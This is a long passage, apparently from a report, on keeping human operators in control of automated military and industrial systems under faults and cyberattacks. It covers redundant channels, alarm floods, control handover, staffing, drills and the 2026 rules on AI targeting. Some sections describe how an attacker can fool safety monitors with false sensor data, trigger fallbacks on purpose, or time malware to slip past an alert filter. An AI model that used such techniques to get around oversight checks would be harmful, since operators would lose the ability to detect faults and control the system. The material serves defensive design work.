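Adding a third channel would reduce the 51 only to 50 if the shared causes disable all three. Halving the shared causes from 5 to 2.5 percent would reduce the 51 to about 26, so a designer with money for one improvement should usually separate the two existing channels.

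A missile hit can push the shared part towards 100 percent if both cables run through the same compartment. An intrusion can do the same if both computers run the same software. The second channel then adds almost no protection. The danger is greater than even the last row shows, because that row is based on channels still failing only once in 1,000 uses, and an attacker who has found a flaw can use it whenever they like.

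Snyder and Heitzenrater use an aircraft's hydraulic lines to illustrate the difference between accidental failures and cyberattacks. Several lines with separate pumps and routes are unlikely to fail together by accident. But if the extra components share a design, one cyberattack may work on all of them. Snyder and Heitzenrater recommend that every critical function have at least one backup that differs enough from the primary system that a single attack is unlikely to affect both, such as one that uses another type of processor. They call this "cyber separability".

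What the channels must not share therefore depends on the threat.

| Threat | What the two channels should not share |
|---|---|
| Wear | Parts |
| Programming error | Software |
| Intrusion | Software, network connections and passwords |
| Missile or fire | Location, power and cooling |

Different designs cost more to build, test and maintain, and they can give an intruder more ways in. If either of two channels can open a valve, an intruder needs to control only one of them. Requiring both to agree would prevent this, but then losing either channel would disable the valve. At the failure rate above, that would happen about twice in 1,000 uses instead of once in a million. The added security may not justify the extra failures for a valve that must open in an emergency. Snyder and Heitzenrater admit that it is too early to write a military standard for cyber separability, and they support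 separability with an engineering argument, not a measured reduction in successful attacks.

### Deceiving the monitor or setting it off

A verified monitor can still make the wrong decision if its readings are false. In the diving example, the monitor calculated that the aircraft would descend to 1,200 feet before recovering, 200 feet above the limit. If an attacker had made the altitude read 300 feet too high, the monitor would have let the aircraft descend to 900 feet, 100 feet below the limit. So a monitor that uses the same sensors as the main controller is not an independent channel, however carefully engineers have checked its code.

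Software can look for false data by comparing each reading with a prediction and raising an alarm if they differ too much. An attacker who knows how the prediction works can keep the difference small enough to look like ordinary noise. Sabouri reports that such detectors typically catch only 35 to 75 percent of attacks on robots, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each triggered an automatic manoeuvre.

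A better check is to compare sensor readings against physical laws. The forces on a walking robot's feet, for example, must match its weight and acceleration, so an attacker who falsifies one sensor must falsify several others consistently to avoid detection. Sabouri presents this as a direction for research. It would not stop an intruder who controls every reading.

An intruder may also stay within the limits. Snyder and Heitzenrater point out that a system can behave unacceptably even when every component works normally, if the wrong person is in control. A monitor that prevents crashes would let an intruder fly a drone to an enemy airfield unless it also enforced a geographic boundary.

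Attackers can also trigger the fallback on purpose. False terrain warnings made 20 of the 30 pilots in the A320 experiment abandon a landing. An automatic system that accepted the same false data would have climbed without the pilots' approval. The attacker benefits from whatever the fallback sacrifices. For example, a drone that lands when it loses contact may land where an enemy can capture it.

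Designers can limit the harm from an unnecessary fallback by keeping it short and returning control afterward. An unnecessary Auto GCAS recovery usually takes a few seconds before the pilot has control again, although in combat a sudden climb could expose a low-flying jet to enemy radar. Requiring two independent sensors to agree makes a false trigger harder to cause, but it also lets an attacker block a necessary recovery by disabling one of them. For a fighter close to the ground, missing a necessary climb is worse than making an unnecessary one, while a walking robot on a staircase may be safer if it keeps going.

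### Transferring control safely

Sabouri proposes four requirements for transferring control from a person to a machine. They are for robots whose remote operators may wear virtual-reality headsets. An attacker can make an operator wearing one sick or disoriented by delaying or altering the headset's images, and the robot may then have to take over.

- The transfer should be graduated, so that the robot takes more control the more impaired the operator is.
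- It should be stable, so that the change of control does not itself make the robot fall.
- It should resist attack, because an adversary might trigger it to remove the operator and then exploit the less capable automation.
- It should be reversible, so that the operator can take control back after recovering.

These requirements can conflict with each other and with the time available. Auto GCAS is reversible but not graduated, because it takes full control at the last moment, as pilots preferred. The blended F-16 controller is graduated, but it must start intervening earlier. A gradual transfer suits a problem that develops over minutes. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest that people should weigh their options when they have time, and weapons may need to operate more automatically when they do not.

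Reversibility is the hardest property to reconcile with resistance to attack. If the operator can always take back control, so can an intruder who has stolen the operator's password. But if the robot can refuse to return control, a false alarm can lock out a healthy operator. A partial solution is to enforce the safety limits no matter who is in command.

The robot also has to recognise when the operator is impaired. Sabouri cites a detector of headset sickness that scored 91 percent on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, but it was tested on seated users who were not controlling a robot. In another study, deliberately altered data reduced the accuracy of such detectors by a factor of more than four. An attacker could alter data in the same way to hide an operator's sickness or make a healthy operator appear unfit.

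## Giving operators a task they can do

People still have to make some decisions when a system is in a fallback state. A warship's crew has to decide whether to fire at a radar track, and a plant operator may have to decide whether to take a valve off automatic. The designer can make each of these decisions depend on a few facts, then check that the system could still supply those facts after a fault, an intrusion or a hit. The following list is an example of where such a check might start.

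| Decision | Facts needed | Source that might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the feedwater valve? | Water level; whether automatic control is on | A separate level gauge; a light wired directly to the controller |
| Fire at an approaching track? | Whether it is in a return corridor; whether IFF is working | A paper copy of the return plan; a recent test on a known friendly aircraft |
| Ignore a terrain warning? | Height above ground; whether the runway is in sight | Radio altimeter; the window |
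| Trust the grid control screen? | Whether the breakers match the display | A telephone call to someone at the substation |

The last column is the hardest to fill. If no source would survive, or if a decision needs 15 facts instead of two, the operator probably can't make that decision under pressure, so the designer should choose a default in advance.

Operators will sometimes fail even at a well-designed task. According to *Control systems*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), engineers assessing a well-designed system typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in 100, but no lower. If a dangerous fault occurs once a year, an operator who fails one time in 100 would allow an accident about once a century. A plant that can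 tolerate only one accident in 10,000 years would therefore need other protection that reduces the accident rate by a further factor of 100. HSE's failure rates are planning assumptions, not measurements, and they are probably too optimistic for an operator whose instruments give false readings.

### Showing what can be trusted now

When equipment fails, the operator first needs to know that it has failed. The new watch on USS Gettysburg did not know about the ship's IFF faults, but could have learned of them from a simple list of which sensors and functions were working.

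Such a list is easy to get wrong. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. This error can occur if a display shows the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's measured position, or if the position sensor fails.

A panel that lights up only for known faults has a similar weakness, because a silent failure leaves it dark. A safer panel would show when each function last passed an independent check, for example "IFF: correct reply from a known friendly aircraft, 4 minutes ago". If too much time passed without another check, the entry would change from "working" to "unconfirmed". With checks every ten minutes, a silent fault that they could detect would stay hidden for five minutes on average and ten at most. A function with an intermittent fault like Gettysburg's could pass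 one check and fail a minute later, so the panel should also show recent failures.

The panel also has to show what depends on a failed part. The National Academies recommend mapping these dependencies for AI systems to identify which later processes would suffer if the AI degraded or failed. Such a map would have helped airline crews flying through GPS spoofing see which other equipment a false position had affected.

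The evidence for these panels is mostly indirect. Transparency made automation failures less harmful in most of the experiments Wickens reviewed, and missing indicators caused trouble in the Shadwell trials and on Air France 447. But none of those studies compared crews with and without a health display while the system was under attack or badly damaged. The National Academies say researchers still need to learn how to convey whether an AI system's data are valid and whether the system can do its task.

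Autonomous ships supervised from shore need this kind of display too. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, examined 100 studies of such ships and found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose a display that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts what it explains, and when. That seems sensible, since an operator with 20 seconds to respond can't use a long explanation, but it is still a proposal, and the workload estimate could be wrong.

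### Alarm limits and the Milford Haven flood

Engineers have gone further with alarms than with any other task in setting limits on what an operator should have to handle. The best-known guide is number 191, first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body. According to PWEmag's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), the fourth edition adds material on remote sites. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the two main benchmarks as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

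Real plants have been far from this. The table takes its figures from Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011).

| | Guideline | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms permanently on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

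The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the figures are at least 15 years old and come from Matrikon, which sold alarm-management software and so had an interest in showing a problem.

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators kept part of it running for about five hours until an explosion injured 26 people. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, about 25 times the rate that EEMUA's guide later recommended. If each alarm had needed 30 seconds of attention, they would have kept both operators busy for more than an hour.

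Priorities help an operator decide which alarms to leave alone. If 35 percent of those 275 alarms had been high priority, as in the industry figures, the operators would have had 96 urgent alarms. At the recommended 5 percent, they would have had about 14, which is still too many to deal with in 11 minutes but few enough to read.

Limiting the number of alarms might not have been enough to prevent the explosion. HSE also blamed screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. An operator with only ten alarms and a false valve reading could still have misdiagnosed the fault, but shutting the unit down would not have required a diagnosis.

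Operators who receive too many alarms stop using them. With as few as ten alarms a minute, they quickly abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem, according to the Energy Institute. Operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 on an ordinary day, and 8,500 in one 12-hour shift during an earlier incident.

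Much of this noise comes from a few alarms. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85 percent of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 percent. The average rate fell by 26 percent from about one a minute, but was still roughly seven times the guideline. Permanently lit alarms fell from 30 to eight, which is within the guideline. Removing and changing alarms therefore helps, but reaching the recommended rate usually takes a redesign. The institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) adds that companies struggle to cut alarms tenfold without also cutting what operators know about the plant.

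The rates are rules of thumb. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, also treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, which ends when the rate drops below five. The accidents at Longford and Milford Haven show that people cannot handle hundreds of alarms, but not that ten is the right limit.

Combat damage is harder because the alarms may all be real, so deleting some could hide real faults. Grouping the alarms works better. Shadwell's computer marked neighbouring compartments with dead sensors as one damaged area, which gave the damage control officer one problem instead of dozens.

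*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting alerts to how busy the crew is. Its example is a submarine's cybersecurity display, which covers nearly 1,000 devices and puts a serious intrusion in the same list as an outdated printer. The crew can never clear some of the alerts at sea, so the sailor on watch learns to ignore the list.

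Their software would estimate the crew's workload from data the submarine already collects, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has changed course. It would then choose one of four responses to each alert:

- deal with it automatically and keep a record
- show the sailor only the riskiest step in the computer's reasoning
- show the sailor all of the reasoning
- send it to experts ashore, if the submarine can communicate

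As the workload rises, the software shows the sailor fewer alerts. It also estimates exposure to attack, and shows more alerts when outside connections are open. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the submarine's data predicts how well people review alerts. An attacker could also exploit this filtering by planting malware in port that waits until the submarine is deep, busy and disconnected, when the software would hide the most alerts. The stored record would reveal the attack later, but perhaps too late.

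### Keeping people active

Intermediate automation leaves some of the work to a person so that they stay in practice and keep track of what is happening. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. The studies of licensed nuclear crews found no such trade-off, so the case for intermediate automation is moderately strong and may depend on the job.

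Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, call passive monitoring "insufficient" for people supervising military AI. They want compulsory checkpoints when an operation reaches a set level of escalation, along with reviews and auditable records. Autonomy would vary with the mission and its risks. Their essay reports no test of the scheme, and a checkpoint only helps if there is time for it. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to act could not use a 30-second review. Annett and Giordano partly accept this, since in their scheme people control the most autonomous systems beforehand, through design, testing and limits on use, and make no judgement at the moment of action.

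An easier way to keep people involved is to send them a sample of routine cases to review. Conklin and colleagues include such forced reviews because they fear that sailors using their software would otherwise learn to approve whatever it shows them. The gauge-watching experiments give this idea some support, as people caught more failures when the computer's reliability varied. But the reviews could also become routine if nothing in the sample is ever wrong, so it should include planted errors.

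Sharing the work can also confuse people about who is doing what. The National Academies expect future teams to pass tasks back and forth between people and AI as conditions change, and note that everyone would then need to know the current assignments. The crew of the John S. McCain lost track of a single transfer of steering. For a system that may suffer damage, a fixed division of work is probably safer than a flexible one, even if it is less efficient when nothing is damaged. Where control must move, the display should show everyone who needs to know where it is.

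### Staffing for several failures at once

The Energy Institute advises companies to check that they have enough staff to manage alarms during a plant disturbance, when demand is highest. A rough minimum is:

people needed = (faults at once × minutes per fault) ÷ minutes available, rounded up

Six faults that take five minutes each add up to 30 minutes of work, so two people are enough if all six must be under control within 15 minutes. Twelve faults would need four people. A warship that expects one of those four to be injured needs a fifth, stationed where the same hit won't reach. This calculation assumes that people can work separately and that each fault is as simple as it looks, so it gives the minimum number of people.

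Reinforcements help less than one would expect from their numbers. The National Academies warn that people who join a team at short notice may use different terms, work in different places and know little about what their colleagues can do. Briefing them also takes time from the people already at work. A short written status list would help here for the same reason it helps the original crew.

Outside experts may be unreachable just when the crew needs them. Conklin and colleagues point out that a submarine under strain may also be unable to contact shore. Waymo's remote staff had a similar difficulty when the San Francisco power cut disrupted phone networks. A staffing plan that relies on distant help should include enough people on site to manage until the link returns.

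More people will not help if the fact that matters stays with the wrong person, as happened on Gettysburg if Eyer's version is correct.

### Practising with things broken

The Milford Haven investigators found that the refinery had not trained its operators for a long and stressful upset. The Air France pilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude either. In Ukraine, by contrast, electricity companies restored power with crews who were used to switching by hand. These cases suggest that practice matters, though none isolates its effect.

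The type of practice matters too. After the Army added confusing cases to their training, Patriot crews still made mistakes in tests. The programmers who reviewed an AI agent's code fixed more of the silent defects after seeing their own results, which is a reason to tell crews what they missed. People forget step-by-step procedures more easily than continuous control, so a crew may need to rehearse switching to a backup panel more often than steering.

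A useful training programme would introduce failures and losses without warning, on a simulator or on equipment isolated from the live process. A sensor might fail silently in one session, and in another several displays might agree on a false value, so that the crew has to find a source outside the network. Instructors could also declare two people injured or cut the link to headquarters. The sessions would test whether the crew can still make the few decisions assigned to it and measure how long that takes.

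It takes many drills to show that operators are reliable. A crew that fails one drill in ten has just under a 5 percent chance (0.9^29) of passing 29 in a row, so 29 straight successes are reasonable evidence that the true failure rate is below one in ten. The same strength of evidence for a rate below one in 100 would take 299 straight successes.

A crew that drills monthly would need almost two and a half years for the first and 25 years for the second. Organisations can pool results from similar crews, but they should be sceptical of anyone who claims the better of HSE's two figures after a week of tests. The drills would also have to resemble the real emergency, which is hard to establish for combat damage.

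There is little guidance on designing such tests for people who work with AI. The National Academies found limited research on keeping teams of people and AI effective near or beyond the AI's limits. They also noted that operators may have to watch the AI for signs of attack as well as for mistakes. Operators already have trouble watching for mistakes, and this would add a second monitoring task.

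### Can better displays restore awareness?

Endsley and the National Academies put more faith in awareness than much of the evidence on failures supports. The National Academies say that designers already have tested principles for supporting awareness, and want displays that fit each person's role and show what colleagues know and expect to happen. They cite a review that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. But a count of studies does not show how strong the link is, and Bakdash and colleagues found it weak on average.

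Others doubt that awareness can be restored in the time available. Bainbridge thought that failures lasting only seconds required an automatic response, and Hawley came to think it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a nearly autonomous weapon reliably. Part of the difficulty is that even an excellent display may not save enough time. If an operator takes 5 seconds to notice a problem, 20 to understand it, 10 to decide and 5 to act, the response takes 40 seconds. The display might cut understanding to 5 seconds and the total to 25, which is fast enough if the operator has 30 seconds but not if they have 10.

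A false display is a separate problem, because when an intruder controls the data, a clearer presentation makes the deception easier to understand and perhaps more convincing. The National Academies recognise this problem and list ways to detect and overcome attacks on awareness among the methods researchers have yet to develop. A source outside the intruder's reach can help, as the runway lights helped the A320 pilots, but the protection then comes more from the source's independence than from the display's design.

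The positions are closer than they seem, because the National Academies do not expect a person "on the loop" to step in before the automation makes an error. The two sides still disagree about how much effort to put into awareness when the crew has minutes and some of its information is still good. In the Shadwell trials, better information and remote controls accounted for most of the improvement in putting out fires, and the Qantas crew used its 50 minutes well. Endsley's approach is stronger in such cases, but much weaker when a missile is seconds away.

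### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2023 version, still in force in September 2026, also requires realistic tests of the weapon against adversaries who adapt, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and feedback on the system's status. Training must cover the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.

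These are good requirements, but the directive does not explicitly require anyone to measure how well operators perform with false displays, missing sensors or injured colleagues. The people who plan a realistic test could include all of these conditions, but a weapon could also pass after being tested only with an alert crew and working instruments.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers high-risk AI, including safety components in the supply of electricity, water and heating, but not systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the systems' limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their output, and stop them in a safe state. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults,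 for instance through backups, and to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, such as tampering with their training data.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act nearly assumes that operators have the broad awareness they often lack. Its most practical provision is the safe stop, because an operator can use it without diagnosing the fault, although some machines cannot stop safely. Article 15 covers faults and attacks but mainly concerns the machine. Neither article explicitly requires a test of whether an overseer can notice a fault or attack and respond in time, though a company could use such a test as evidence that its oversight is effective.

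Both articles were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

A US Senate committee has proposed going further than the directive. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require ways to intervene in or end an operation, adequate monitoring data, records of how the system selected targets, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. It would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register may be the most valuable of these measures, because near misses would include cases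 that operators caught, which accident reports leave out.

| Rule | Main help for the operator | Explicit test of operators in degraded conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Clear interface, system status, training | No, but realistic tests of the weapon |
| Senate draft, 2026 | Monitoring data, intervention, manual control | No, but tests against adaptive adversaries |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop | No |
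| AI Act, Article 15 | A system that resists faults and attacks | No |

Manual control is a doubtful fail-safe for a weapon that acts in seconds, because it gives the operator the most work at the worst moment. The draft's tests would also depend on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, and the Arms Control Association reports that the year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

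### The 2026 debate over AI targeting

The Senate committee acted two days after news that President Trump had directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In its draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology while keeping people responsible for the use of force. The draft would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

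People disagree over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But definitions determine which systems the rules cover, and much of the concern in 2026 was about software that only recommends a target and leaves the decision to a person.

At a congressional human rights hearing on 16 September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person approving a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Another witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, warned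 that it may become difficult to tell whether anyone really exercised judgement before a strike.

The witnesses gave no count of how often reviewers miss a wrong target, but their testimony fits the evidence from other fields. The nurses given misleading AI predictions did worse even though they had the patients' data in front of them, and the crew of Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft even though a captain approved each shot.

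A faster system can use up the time for checking without anyone deciding to reduce it. Suppose ten analysts each spend ten minutes on a recommended target, so that together they can check 60 an hour. If the software starts to produce 180 an hour and the staff stays the same, each check shrinks to 3 minutes 20 seconds. To keep the original ten minutes, the unit would need 30 analysts, or would have to leave two-thirds of the recommendations unused. (The figures are invented.)

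Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that policymakers should consider whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is. Small changes in the input can greatly change the output of a statistical AI system, so an analyst who has learned its usual mistakes may not recognise the next one. Chapa also suggested better AI education for people who work on targeting. This would help them ask better questions, but they would also need time to get answers. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI set "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, and a unit that judges its performance by speed has little reason to leave recommendations unused.
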